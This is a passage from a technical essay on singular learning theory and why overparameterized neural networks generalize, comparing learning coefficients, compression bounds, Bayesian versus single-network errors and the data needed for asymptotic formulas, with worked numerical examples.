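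The tightest recent bounds concern fine-tuning. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on tasks where a program can check the answer. They then taught what it had learned to a second copy of the original model by adjusting only a small set of numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. Only these adjustments count towards the file size. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the second copy's measured accuracy and 9–51% above the original model's. Standard LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains fewer parameters, gave vacuous bounds for the same model. Zhu and colleagues' guarantees hold only for new tasks from the same source as the training tasks, and they don't explain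 why the original model generalizes.

A common complaint is that these bounds apply to a compressed or randomized version of the network, not the trained network itself. A more important gap for our question is that they do not explain why training finds compressible networks. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they can infer from the training curve that a model contains little information, but cannot explain why it does.

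### Wilson's argument that soft biases are enough

Wilson thinks that explaining why overparameterized networks generalize needs no new theory. He would agree with Skalse that a polynomial of enormous degree predicts poorly if nothing makes it prefer low powers, but such a preference is easy to add. He adds a penalty Σ γʲwⱼ² to the loss, where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than one, so higher powers are penalized more. With this penalty, a polynomial of order 150 fits simple data with simple curves and more complicated data with more complicated ones, and it can still fit pure noise exactly. On three test problems, a penalized polynomial of order 15 did at least as well as both an ordinary quadratic and an unpenalized polynomial of order 15, whatever the sample size.

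He calls this preference a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a hard restriction such as a low maximum degree. With soft biases, a model can have any number of parameters, and compression bounds can still certify the result because they depend on how compressible the learned solution is, not on every solution the model could express. In his view, adding parameters makes a network more flexible and also strengthens its preference for compressible solutions, because flat solutions then occupy a larger share of parameter space. He cites evidence that larger networks have fewer effective parameters after training and that larger language models favor simpler sequences.

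This is a convincing answer to question (i), how an overparameterized model can generalize at all. It again shows that degeneracy is not required. The polynomial of order 150 is a regular model with λ = 75.5 for every target (given enough distinct inputs), and the penalty acts like a prior, which does not change λ.

It does less to answer question (ii), because Wilson chose the penalty on high powers, whereas nobody designed neural networks' preference for simple functions. He calls the reason larger models seem to have a stronger compression bias "a fascinating open question". He also accepts that neural networks are unusual in other ways, including how they learn features and how well one design works across many kinds of data.

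### How they compare with singular learning theory

| Account | Number at finite n? | Tells architectures apart? | Depends on the data? | Covers learned features? | Covers the optimizer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel theory | Yes, the average error | Yes, through the kernel | Yes | No | Yes, for very wide networks |
| Implicit bias | Mainly for linear models | Few general results | Yes | Few general results | Yes |
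| Architecture theorems | Growth rates, usually without constants | Yes | Yes, for chosen tasks | Yes, without describing them | Yes, for broad classes |
| Compression bounds, including Wilson's argument | Yes, an upper limit | Only through file size | Yes | Yes, without explaining them | Any optimizer, without explaining it |
| Singular learning theory | Only by extrapolation | In principle | Yes, through the true distribution | Yes, in principle | No, it assumes Bayesian learning |

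No account does well in every column. Kernel theory comes closest to predicting actual errors, but only by leaving out feature learning. Compression bounds cover the largest models but are very imprecise. Suppose a network has λ = 5,000 and 50,000 training examples, so λ/n is 0.1 nats. If we could describe the network in λ·log n nats (about 54,000), the inequality would still allow its true error rate to exceed its training error rate by 74 percentage points. However, the bound would hold at that sample size, whereas λ/n might not.

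Singular learning theory has a suitable quantity for comparing architectures but few results. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) suggests comparing architectures by their marginal likelihood, which Watanabe's free energy formula approximates, and offers its own methods as a blueprint for calculating it. If we knew λ for a convolutional and a fully connected network on the same photographs, we could make a version of that comparison for large n, but nobody knows those values exactly for networks of realistic size. Jacot thinks the neural tangent kernel already allows useful comparisons, because it shows which features an architecture responds to.

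Singular learning theory adds a measure of each solution's complexity, λ, that does not depend on the choice of coordinates. In the ReLU example, λ is 1/2 at both settings, although the curvature differs by a factor of 50. λ can also differ between two solutions with equal loss, such as the two bracket-checking algorithms in Wang and Murfet's experiment. The two algorithms can also compress to files of different sizes, but those sizes depend on the compression program and can change when we rescale the weights. PAC-Bayes bounds can be made independent of coordinates, but they depend on the chosen prior much more than λ does.

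Gradient descent, unlike a Bayesian learner, depends on the choice of coordinates. In the earlier example with input (2, 1) and output 5, suppose we write w₂ as 10v and train w₁ and v instead. The model can express the same functions, and λ is still 1/2 at every solution. But gradient descent from zero now ends at w₁ = 0.10 and w₂ = 4.81 instead of (2, 1). For the new input (0, 1), the prediction changes from 1 to 4.81.

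## How the learning coefficient grows with width and depth

Mathematicians have found exact values of λ for a few simple families of networks and upper bounds for several others. These results are supporters' most specific evidence about neural networks. In the families below, λ grows far more slowly than the parameter count as networks get wider or deeper, and in some it stops growing.

### Linear networks

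A linear network has layers of weights but no nonlinear units, so it just multiplies its input by one matrix after another. With a single hidden layer it is the reduced-rank regression model, y = BAx plus Gaussian noise, where A carries the inputs to the hidden units and B carries those to the outputs. Aoyagi and Watanabe found λ for this model in 2005, for every combination of widths and every rank of the true map, as *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) notes. (The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that survive multiplication by it.)

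A linear network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs has 200 parameters, so d/2 = 100. If the true map has full rank, λ is 50. The network can only express 10×10 matrices, and all 100 entries have to be right, as in an ordinary regression with 100 coefficients. The other 100 degrees of freedom only change how the matrix is factored.

If the true map is zero, λ falls to 37.5. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, give a simple rule that explains this number. In a linear network of any depth, λ is exactly half the number of independent conditions a solution has to satisfy, counted where that number is smallest. Setting A to zero makes BA = 0 but takes 100 conditions. Giving A rank five takes 25 conditions, and having B send the five-dimensional image of A to zero takes another 50, for a total of 75.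 No other rank of A gives a smaller total, and half of 75 is 37.5. In other singular models, half the number of conditions is only an upper limit on λ, which is why they call linear networks "mildly singular".

When the true map is zero, λ is 62.5 below d/2. Surplus parameters account for 50 of that, and the simplicity of the true map accounts for only 12.5. Even that small a reduction requires a very simple true map, since λ is still 47 when the map has rank five.

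How much of the reduction in λ below d/2 comes from the simplicity of the true map depends on the shape of the network. With only two hidden units between ten inputs and ten outputs, there are 40 parameters, so d/2 is 20. λ is 18 when the true map has rank two and 9.5 when it is the zero map, so most of the reduction here comes from the true map being simple.

*Learning under Singularity* (2024) compares the formula with an estimate in a small case with three inputs, three hidden units, four outputs and a true rank of three. The formula gives λ = 6 and the estimate was 6.33, both below d/2, which is 10.5. But we have to know the true rank to use the formula. Drton and Plummer (2013) point out in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* that this is awkward for a statistician who wants to use λ to choose the rank.

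*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, by Miki Aoyagi, restates her exact formula for the learning coefficient of linear networks with any number of layers. The table gives its values for networks with ten units in every layer.

| Weight matrices | Parameters | d/2 | λ, full-rank truth | λ, zero truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 37.5 |
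| 5 | 500 | 250 | 50 | 30 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 27.5 |

With ten or more matrices, reaching zero takes the fewest conditions when ten of them remove one dimension each. The first removal takes one condition, the second two, and so on up to ten, for a total of 55. An eleventh matrix cannot lower that total. Biases also raise λ only a little, by half the number of outputs, or 5 here, however many layers have them.

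Aoyagi concludes that λ decreases as layers are added and counts this among the theoretical reasons why deep linear networks are effective. The table supports her only in part, since λ stays the same for a full-rank truth and stops falling after ten matrices for a zero truth. Extra layers also don't expand what a linear network can compute. But the table does show that, to leading order, 9,900 redundant parameters don't worsen generalization. For one very simple kind of network, this exactly answers question (i), how an overparameterized model can generalize at all. The table also shows an inductive bias. For large n, the learner needs fewer examples to learn a low-rank map than a full-rank one, and the difference is larger with ten matrices than with two.

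### One hidden layer of smooth units

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) extends the results to networks with one hidden layer of smooth nonlinear units, such as tanh. (The "three layers" are the inputs, the hidden units and the outputs.) The network has more hidden units than it needs to represent the truth. Each needed unit adds half the number of its weights to the upper bound on λ, as in a regular model. The spare units add an amount that Kurumadani calculates as a budgeting problem.

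The spare units' contribution to λ is half the number of terms we can count from the unit's Taylor series around zero. The series contains only certain powers of x, which for tanh are 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Each power gives one term for every combination of an output and a product of inputs of that degree. We count terms from the lowest power up, and stop when their powers add up to the number of incoming weights of the spare units, or when the number of terms reaches the number of outgoing weights of those units. If only part of the last term fits within these limits, we count that fraction.

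Suppose the network has one input, one output and 100 tanh units, without biases, and the true function is zero. The network's Taylor expansion has one term of each odd degree. The degrees of the first ten terms add up to the number of units, 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100, so λ is at most 10/2 = 5, while d/2 is 100. With 400 units, the degrees of the first twenty terms add up to 400 and the bound is 10, so the bound grows only with the square root of the width.

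We can check the 5 by measuring volume directly. The spare units have to cancel at every power of x, which seems to require endlessly many conditions. But if every incoming weight is of size t^(1/40), then the terms with powers of 21 and above are already smaller than √t, and we can ignore them. Shrinking 100 weights that far reduces the volume by a factor of t^(100/40) = t^2.5. The ten lower powers each put one condition on the outgoing weights. The condition for power p reduces the volume by t^(1/2 − p/40), and the ten together by another t^2.5. The total is t^5, hence λ ≤ 5. (At t = 1/60,000, the "small" size t^(1/40) is 0.76, so this limit is a long way off.)

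The upper bound also depends on the activation function. With 100 units and a true function of zero, the bound is 5.2 for swish, a smooth relative of ReLU whose Taylor series has the powers 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and 6.8 for e^x − 1, whose series has every power. For tanh networks with one input, Kurumadani finds that his bounds match the exact values Aoyagi derived earlier. With more inputs, they can be too high. For the linear 10-10-10 network and a true function of zero, his rule gives 50, while the exact value is 37.5.

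For networks that take images as input, the rule usually adds nothing. Take the network from the first section, with 2,352 inputs, ten outputs and 512 hidden units, 100 of them needed, and replace its ReLU units with tanh units without biases. The 412 spare units have 4,120 outgoing weights, fewer than the 23,520 first-power terms, so the higher powers never enter the calculation. The limit is 120,160, close to the figure of about 120,215 that came from counting free weights in the original network, biases included. The higher powers can lower the limit only when there are more spare hidden units than inputs.

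All of these are upper bounds, so the true λ could be lower still. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that λ at a solution is at least half the rank of the Hessian there. The rank is the number of directions in which the loss rises quadratically. In the 10-10-10 linear network with a zero truth, the rank is 75 at a solution where A and B both have rank five, so the lower bound is 37.5, which is exactly λ. λ is also 37.5 where A and B are both zero, but the Hessian vanishes there, so the lower bound is only zero.

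### Deep ReLU networks

The standard theorems require the loss to be an analytic function of the weights, and the corner in the ReLU function breaks this condition. Aoyagi handles networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units by dividing the inputs into regions where the same units are active and adding up linear formulas for groups of units. *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2023) bounds the free energy of deep ReLU networks without using the general theory.

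They assume that a ReLU network, perhaps a small one, generates the data, and that the learner is at least as wide and as deep. The average free energy then satisfies

E[Fₙ] ≤ n·S + λ_ReLU·log n + C,

where S is the entropy of the truth and C does not depend on n. If the inputs are bounded or never negative, λ_ReLU is half the number of parameters in the network that generates the data. The size of the learner doesn't appear in it. For other inputs there is an additional term, half the number of connections from spare units in the first hidden layer to needed units in the next layer. (The paper attributes the "half the parameters" reading to the formula with this additional term, but it only fits the one without.)

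Suppose the true network has ten inputs, five hidden units and one output, and the learner has 1,000 hidden units. The true network has 5 × 11 + 6 = 61 parameters, so λ_ReLU is 30.5 for bounded inputs. In the general case, the learner's 995 spare units add 497.5, which raises λ_ReLU to 528. The learner has 12,001 parameters, so d/2 is 6,000.5.

The proof shows where C comes from. For every n, even without the condition of relatively finite variance, the average free energy is at most n·S minus the logarithm of ∫ exp(−n·K(w))·φ(w) dw. Restricting the integral to part of the weight space can only make it smaller, so any region gives a valid bound. Nagayasu and Watanabe choose a region where the learner contains a copy of the true network, with each copied weight within 1/√n of its true value. The spare units have negative incoming weights and negative biases, so they always output zero and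 their outgoing weights can be anything. Any spare layers pass the signal on. Everywhere in this region, K(w) is at most a constant times 1/n. Only the copied weights are confined more tightly as n grows, so only they contribute to λ.

### What the constant costs

The signs of the spare weights don't depend on n, but they still have a price, and it goes into C. Suppose the inputs are never negative, like the brightness of pixels, and the prior draws each weight independently and is symmetric around zero. In the example, a spare unit has ten incoming weights and a bias. They are all negative with probability 2⁻¹¹, which costs 7.6 nats. For 995 spare units the cost is about 7,590 nats. With n = 60,000, the term 30.5·log n comes to 336 nats, so the constant is more than twenty times larger than the term the theorem is about. It also grows in proportion to the number of spare units, while λ_ReLU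 stays at 30.5. (The 61 copied weights contribute to C too, but there are only 61 of them.)

In the region that gives 528, by contrast, the spare units can stay on as long as each outgoing weight is within about 1/√n of zero. If the prior spreads these weights over a range of about one, the penalty is roughly ½·log n per unit, or 5.5 nats at n = 60,000.

| Bound for the 10-1000-1 network at n = 60,000 | Nats above n·S, roughly |
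|---|---|
| Spare units switched off (λ_ReLU = 30.5) | 7,900 |
| Outgoing weights near zero (λ_ReLU = 528) | 5,800 |
| BIC penalty (d/2 = 6,000.5) | 66,000 |

The region with the much larger coefficient gives the better bound until n reaches about four million. Both bounds are far below the BIC penalty, so spare units add much less to the free energy than their parameter count suggests, but the argument doesn't show that they add nothing. The free energy in excess of n·S is the sum of the expected errors at every stage so far, so 5,800 nats over 60,000 examples is an average error of about 0.1 nats per example. Treating 30.5/n as the error would instead give 0.0005 nats.

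The guess-and-check theorem of Buzaglo and co-authors also includes a penalty of about 5.5 nats per spare unit (with 256 values per weight), but the penalty appears explicitly rather than inside a constant.

The constant grows much larger with more layers. If the learner has a second hidden layer of 1,000 units, λ_ReLU is still 30.5, but the proof now requires 995 units in the new layer to have 1,001 negative parameters each. This adds about 690,000 nats, or more than 11 per example. Nagayasu and Watanabe summarize their result as showing that the Bayesian generalization error does not increase even if the network is made very large. That is a fair description of the coefficient, but not of what they prove at any ordinary sample size. The actual free energy may well be much lower than these figures, since it averages over all weight settings and the proof uses only one convenient region.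 Keeping the outgoing weights of spare units near zero would again add far fewer nats. Still, a bounded λ doesn't by itself show that extra width and depth don't harm generalization.

### Convolution and skip connections

*Free energy of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Skip Connection* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2023) studies convolutional networks with more filters and layers than the true network needs. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. With skip connections, the paper's upper bound on λ is half the parameter count of the true network, however deep the learner is. Without them, each extra convolutional layer adds (9H + 1)H/2 to the bound, where H is the number of filters in the true network's last convolutional layer.

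The reason is that a spare layer with a skip connection can output zero under many settings of its weights, and the signal goes around it. Without a skip connection, the layer has to copy the signal, which fixes the weights that do the copying. The copy does not have to be exact in a fully connected network, because a later layer can undo any mixing the spare layer introduces, but convolutions lack this flexibility.

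They tested the limits on artificial 4×4-pixel images in two classes. They trained a network with two filters and used its output probabilities as the truth. They then sampled from the posterior of learners with four filters, using Langevin dynamics (gradient descent with added noise), and averaged the results over ten repetitions. If λ/n accurately predicts the test error, n times that error should be close to λ.

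| Learner | n × test error (standard error) | Upper limit on λ | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spare layer | 16.0 (1.9) | 13 | 25 |
| One spare layer, no skip | 10.0 (0.9) | 32 | 99 |
| Two spare layers, no skip | 58.4 (2.3) | 51 | 173 |
| One spare layer, skip | 11.4 (2.3) | 13 | 99 |
| Two spare layers, skip | 15.6 (1.2) | 13 | 173 |

Every measured value is well below d/2, and with skip connections the error hardly changes as layers are added, as predicted. But three of the five values exceed what should be an upper limit, and without skip connections one spare layer appears to lower the error while two raise it sharply. Nagayasu and Watanabe attribute these deviations to the sampler, which may need much longer runs in high dimensions. That could be right, but it means the experiment is only weak evidence for the theorem. The two theorems also give only upper limits on λ, so the higher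 limit for networks without skip connections does not prove that their λ is higher.

### If the truth is not a small network

The limits for ReLU networks and for convolutional networks with skip connections are half the number of parameters in the smallest network of the same general kind that could have generated the data. If that network is nearly as large as the learner, both limits are close to d/2 and we learn little from them.

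Nagayasu and Watanabe's inequality still holds when no ReLU network reproduces the truth exactly, as long as some network's divergence from it is negligible compared with 1/n. With 60,000 examples, that divergence would have to be well below 0.00002 nats. This requirement gets stricter as n grows, so the approximating network must get larger, and its λ grows too.

For example, suppose the best network with p parameters differs from the truth by 1/p nats. Leaving out the constant, the free energy in excess of n·S is then at most about n/p + (p/2)·log n. At n = 60,000, this bound is smallest with about 104 parameters, which gives an average error of 0.019 nats per example. At n = 6,000,000, it is smallest with about 877 parameters, and the average error is 0.0023 nats. A hundred times more data therefore lowers the average error about eightfold, whereas with a fixed λ and no constant it would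 fall about seventyfold. Overparameterization is still harmless in this calculation, but λ/n no longer describes the learning curve.

The CIFAR-10 photographs are a harder test. As calculated earlier, an error of 0.1 nats per image with 50,000 images requires a λ of about 5,000, so the ReLU theorem would need a true network with at most 10,000 parameters. In a fully connected network, one hidden unit that reads 2,352 inputs has 2,353 parameters, so the true network could have only four hidden units. Four units reading raw pixels are very unlikely to be able to tell cats from lorries. A convolutional layer with 16 filters that reads 16 channels has 2,320 parameters, so the same limit allows about four such layers. An answer to question (ii), why networks do well on the data people actually train them on, would need this kind of difference between architectures. But this explanation depends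 on whether a small convolutional network could have produced the labels of real photographs, which none of these theorems can establish.

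## Bayesian averages and single trained networks

The λ/n law translates the values and bounds for λ into test error, but it describes a learner that averages its predictions over the whole posterior. Practitioners train and test a single network. Forré raised this gap in his comment on Skalse's post, noting that deep learning researchers usually use SGD to search for a single best-fitting setting of the weights.

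### Four kinds of error

*Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 2007) compares two ways of using a posterior. The Bayes learner averages the predictions of all parameter settings, while the Gibbs learner predicts with one setting drawn at random from the posterior. Each learner has an error on new data and an error on the training examples. All four errors are measured relative to the true distribution on the same data, so a training error is negative if the learner fits the examples better than the true distribution does.

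Suppose that the truth is realizable and the parameters are bounded. For large n, the averages of the four errors are

| Learner | Error on new data | Error on training data |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | λ/n | (λ − 2ν)/n |
| Gibbs | (λ + ν)/n | (λ − ν)/n |

where ν is the singular fluctuation. It cannot be negative, because averaging predictions never gives a higher loss than the average loss of the separate predictions. A single draw from the posterior therefore does worse than the Bayesian average by ν/n. For both learners, the gap between test and training error is 2ν/n, so λ has no effect on it.

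In a regular model, λ and ν both equal d/2, so the Bayes error is d/(2n) on new data and −d/(2n) on the training data, while the Gibbs error is d/n on new data and zero on the training data. We can check the errors on new data by estimating the mean of a normal distribution with variance one, where d = 1. The sample mean varies around the true mean with variance 1/n, and a draw from the posterior varies around the sample mean with the same variance. The divergence is half the squared distance between the estimated and true means, so the average error is 1/(2n) for the sample mean and 1/n for the draw. Here the best-fitting parameter predicts as well as the Bayesian average to leading order, and only the random draw is worse.

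In singular models λ and ν generally differ. Watanabe lists several families of models with known values of λ but gives no such list for ν. We can estimate ν from the training data using the functional variance, which is the sum of the variances of each training example's log-likelihood across the posterior. Its average tends to 2ν at the ordinary temperature, according to *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (2009). We can then estimate the test loss without knowing the true distribution by adding an estimate of 2ν/n to the Bayes training loss.

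Watanabe tested this on linear networks with six inputs and six outputs, where the true map had rank three. He sampled from the posterior given 500 training examples and averaged the results over 25 datasets.

| Hidden units | Parameters | d/(2n) | λ/n | Measured Bayes error | Estimate from training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 48 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.027 |
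| 5 | 60 | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| 6 | 72 | 0.072 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.031 |

The λ/n law works well for Bayesian averages in a small model with a known λ. The measured errors are 3–5% above λ/n, which is within the sampling error of 25 datasets. Doubling the number of parameters raises the error by less than a quarter.

### Keeping only the best fit

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that give the training data the highest probability, which are also those with the lowest training loss. Watanabe's framework includes it as a limiting case. He raises the likelihood to a power β, the inverse temperature, before forming the posterior. The ordinary posterior has β = 1, and a larger β concentrates it on the best-fitting settings. The two test errors become

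Bayes: [(λ − ν)/β + ν]/n, Gibbs: [λ/β + ν]/n.

As β goes to infinity, both learners become maximum likelihood estimation. The terms containing λ disappear, and both errors approach ν/n, where ν takes its large-β value. Taking the limit in this order isn't rigorous, but the result has the same form as the one derived directly. Murfet and colleagues give the maximum likelihood error as C/n, where C comes from the maximum of a Gaussian process (a collection of jointly normal random numbers, here one for each true parameter). They note that C is generally larger than λ in singular models.

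A linear network with ten inputs, one hidden unit and ten outputs shows where the maximum comes from. Suppose the true map is zero and the inputs are uncorrelated with variance one. Every map this network can compute is a strength s times a pattern, which combines one direction among the inputs with one among the outputs. At s = 0 all patterns give the same function. If we fix the pattern and estimate only s, noise in the data makes the estimate Z/√n, where Z is a standard normal variable. The error is then Z²/(2n), which averages 1/(2n). But maximum likelihood also fits the pattern, which means using the one with the largest Z². This largest value averages about 32, so the average error is about 16/n.

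This network has 20 parameters, so d/2 is 10, but λ is only 5 because setting the ten incoming weights to zero is enough to reproduce the truth. Compared with a regular model of the same size, degeneracy halves the error of the Bayesian average and raises the error of maximum likelihood by about 60%. Bayesian prediction averages over many patterns, while maximum likelihood selects the one that fits the noise best.

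Redundant parameters don't always hurt a point estimate. With ten hidden units, the network can express every 10×10 matrix, and maximum likelihood becomes ordinary regression with 100 coefficients. Its error is 50/n, although d/2 is 100. The error stays at 50/n in a network with a hundred weight matrices and 10,000 parameters. For these linear networks, question (i), how an overparameterized model can generalize at all, can be answered without Bayesian averaging, because parameters that only give new ways to write the same functions don't harm maximum likelihood. Redundancy does harm it when the true parameters are close to parameters that give many different functions, any of which might happen to fit the noise. *Generalization Error of Linear Neural Networks in Unidentifiable Cases* analyses the expected error of maximum likelihood in linear networks with one hidden layer, when a smaller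 network could have produced the data.

Nonlinear models can have infinitely many such functions. Watanabe's example is y = a·sin(bx) plus noise, where the true function is zero. If b has no upper limit, no maximum likelihood estimate exists, because a larger b can always improve the fit. Except for special sets of inputs, a fast enough sine wave passes as close as we like to any finite set of points, so two parameters can fit 1,000 examples of pure noise almost perfectly. If the noise has variance one, a has to be about 3.4 to reach the largest of them, and the error on new inputs is about a²/4, or 2.9 nats. The learning coefficient of this model is 1/2, so a Bayesian whose prior keeps b bounded would have an error of about 0.0005 nats. Limiting b to a range with roughly 1,000 distinguishable frequencies lowers the maximum likelihood error to about 0.006 nats, which is still twelve times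 the Bayesian's.

Something similar happens in neural networks. *Likelihood ratio of unidentifiable models and multilayer neural networks* (Fukumizu, 2003) studies how much higher the total log-likelihood of the training data is under the best-fitting network than under the true distribution. In a regular model this excess averages d/2 for large n. If a smaller network generates the data and the learner has at least two redundant hidden units, the excess grows at least as fast as log n. An abstract for *Information geometry and its applications* concludes from this that the degrees of freedom around a singularity can be infinite when measured by the fluctuation of the maximum likelihood estimate. The same singularity reduces the degrees of freedom when they are measured by λ.

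Bounding the weights can keep the excess finite. In *Asymptotic law of likelihood ratio for multilayer perceptron models*, Rynkiewicz (2010) proves that twice the excess converges to the maximum of a squared Gaussian process for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units (smooth units like tanh). He considers bounded weights a natural assumption because computers bound all numbers. But he also requires every outgoing weight to stay at least a fixed distance from zero. This forces spare units to copy needed ones and excludes the switched-off units that accounted for most of the reduction in λ in earlier examples.

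*Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010) concludes that maximum likelihood is not appropriate for singular models, because the estimate often diverges or generalizes very badly. This is hard to reconcile with the success of large networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. Either C is small for real networks and real data, or training doesn't find anything close to the maximum likelihood estimate.

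Murfet and colleagues compared single networks with partly Bayesian ones in small experiments. Their networks had three inputs, one or five hidden ReLU layers with five units each, and two final layers. Networks of the same design with random weights generated the data. Each single network was a MAP point estimate, which maximizes the posterior density and so differs from maximum likelihood only through the prior. For the Bayesian versions, they froze the earlier layers at their MAP values and averaged predictions over posterior samples of the last layer or the last two. The table gives the slope of the test error against 1/n, which corresponds to C for the point estimate.

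| Network | MAP | Last layer averaged | Last two layers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, linear final layers | 10.7 | 6.4 | 9.7 |
| Five hidden layers, linear final layers | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| One hidden layer, ReLU in final layers | 5.3 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Five hidden layers, ReLU in final layers | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.84 |

Averaging helped in every case, by 9% to 58%. In the first row, averaging over two layers worked less well than averaging over one, possibly because the singular posterior was hard to sample. The point estimates also did fairly well. Even the smallest network has roughly 50 weights, so d/2 is about 25, more than twice the highest slope in the table. A single network can therefore do much better than one would expect from its parameter count, at least on targets this simple.

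### Muta and Imaizumi's bound for single networks

Muta and Imaizumi try to connect λ to the test error of one network without assuming a posterior. They start from the previous section's inequality that the rank r of the Hessian at a solution is at most 2λ. To prove it, they choose coordinates in which the expected loss near the solution is a sum of r squares plus a nonnegative remainder. Dropping the remainder can only enlarge the region of low loss, so λ is at least r/2.

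Next they estimate how many substantially different loss functions exist near a global minimum w₀ of the expected loss. The covering number at radius τ is the smallest number of loss functions such that every other one in the neighbourhood lies within τ of at least one of them. For parameters within a distance δ of w₀, they bound it by

[1 + 2L/(τ − Cδ²)]^(2λ),

where L reflects how quickly the loss changes with the weights, and C is another constant. Classical bounds of this kind have the number of parameters in the exponent. The new bound holds only for τ above Cδ², because below that radius the flat directions, which it ignores, could matter.

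A standard argument turns this into a bound on test error. With probability at least 1 − exp(−nη²/(2B²)), every setting within δ of w₀ satisfies

test loss ≤ training loss + 96·√(2λLB/n) + Cδ² + η,

where B is the largest loss in the neighbourhood. The result requires a realizable truth, bounded data and a loss that is analytic in both the data and the weights, so it excludes ReLU networks. The noise in the gradient must also be no larger than a constant times the Hessian, a condition that the usual log loss satisfies. Within these limits the bound holds at finite n, and for any training method that ends within δ of w₀.

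With L and B equal to one, keeping the square-root term below 0.1 takes about 920,000 examples if λ is 1/2 and about nine billion if λ is 5,000. The term Cδ² doesn't shrink with more data, and it is larger than a bound we could get without the theorem. A smooth loss rises at most quadratically from its minimum, so any setting within δ of w₀ has a test loss close to the minimum, whatever the training data. Muta and Imaizumi work through a noiseless linear network with three inputs, two hidden units, ten outputs and a true map of rank one. With uncorrelated inputs of variance one, the test loss within δ of each of their chosen solutions is at most about 2δ² for small δ, while their proof gives a C of at least 32.

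In the same example, λ has little to do with the test error. Muta and Imaizumi compare three solutions that compute exactly the same function, with local learning coefficients of 7, 10.5 and 7. All three have zero test loss, but the square-root term in the bound is 22% larger at the second if the other constants are equal. Muta and Imaizumi consider the bound's adaptation to local geometry an advantage.

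More fundamentally, the proof first derives the covering bound with the Hessian rank as its exponent, then replaces the rank with 2λ, which is at least as large. This replacement can only weaken the bound, so whatever λ measures beyond the Hessian does not improve it. For example, in the 10-10-10 linear network with a zero truth, the rank is zero at the all-zero solution. The square-root term would disappear there if the bound used the rank, but it remains with λ.

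The paper's experiments tested only the inequality between rank and λ, at solutions constructed by hand. In small networks of GELU units (a smooth relative of ReLU), twice the estimated λ was roughly an upper limit on the number of large Hessian eigenvalues. The results for ReLU networks did not clearly support the inequality. The experiments included no trained networks and did not test the bound on test error, so the paper doesn't close the gap between Bayesian averages and trained networks. It assumes that training has already come close to a global minimum of the expected loss, which is most of what an explanation of generalization has to show.

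### How close SGD comes to the posterior

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse sets aside the common objection that SGD differs from Bayesian learning, because he considers gradient descent empirically similar to Bayesian sampling. The MNIST experiments by Mingard and his co-authors give him some support, since SGD and samples from an estimated posterior had similar test errors. But each sample was a single function, so the experiments compared SGD with a Gibbs learner. If SGD behaves like a draw from the posterior, its error should follow (λ + ν)/n, so a low λ does not ensure a low error unless ν is also low.

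In 2020, Murfet and colleagues listed the relation between SGD and the posterior as an open problem. They cited work suggesting that small-batch SGD follows a random process that converges to the posterior if run long enough. Full-batch gradient descent may converge to something else. *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks* (Fukumizu, 1998) found strong overtraining, where further training makes predictions worse, in networks with more hidden units than the true function needs. We would expect this if gradient descent passes through good settings on its way to a poor maximum likelihood estimate. The error of a trained network would then depend on when training stops, and none of the four formulas includes the stopping time.

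## How much data the asymptotic formula needs

Watanabe's theorems fix the network and let n grow without limit. In practice, networks often have about as many parameters as training examples, or more. The 512-unit network from the first section has 24 parameters for every CIFAR-10 training image. The free energy formula doesn't show how large n must be for it to be accurate, so a critic can accept every theorem and still doubt that λ/n applies to such a network.

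### What unlimited data guarantees anyway

Under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a commenter asked Skalse which classical result already guarantees generalization with unlimited data. He cited the agnostic PAC theorem (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). It concerns tasks with two labels and a learner that picks the function with the fewest training errors. Let D be the VC dimension of the learner's functions. In Skalse's statement, a number of examples of order

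(D/ε²)·(1 + log(1/δ))

is enough for the learner to come within ε of the lowest error rate that any of its functions achieves, with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for every distribution of data. If D is finite, the learner therefore approaches the best possible error as n grows, with or without degeneracy.

The theorem guarantees little when data are scarce. A network that can fit any labeling of 50,000 images has a D of at least 50,000. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression comes to about 20 million examples, times a constant that the theorem does not specify. Another commenter objected that such bounds are far looser than what networks achieve. Skalse agreed that the bounds explain generalization only once there are enough data to outweigh the inductive bias. His complaint is that the λ/n theorem also concerns that situation.

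But the rate λ/n depends on the truth, whereas the VC rate, about D/n when the learner can express the truth, is a worst-case bound. For example, the model y = a·sin(bx), used as a classifier, has a VC dimension that grows without limit as we allow higher frequencies b. If the true function is zero, though, λ is 1/2 whatever the highest frequency. So the reply to Skalse is mathematically sound, but it doesn't establish how large n must be before the rate holds. Forré, who made the comparison with VC theory, also listed finite-sample generalization among the things that deep learning researchers want to know and singular learning theory doesn't currently address.

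### Exponentially many examples

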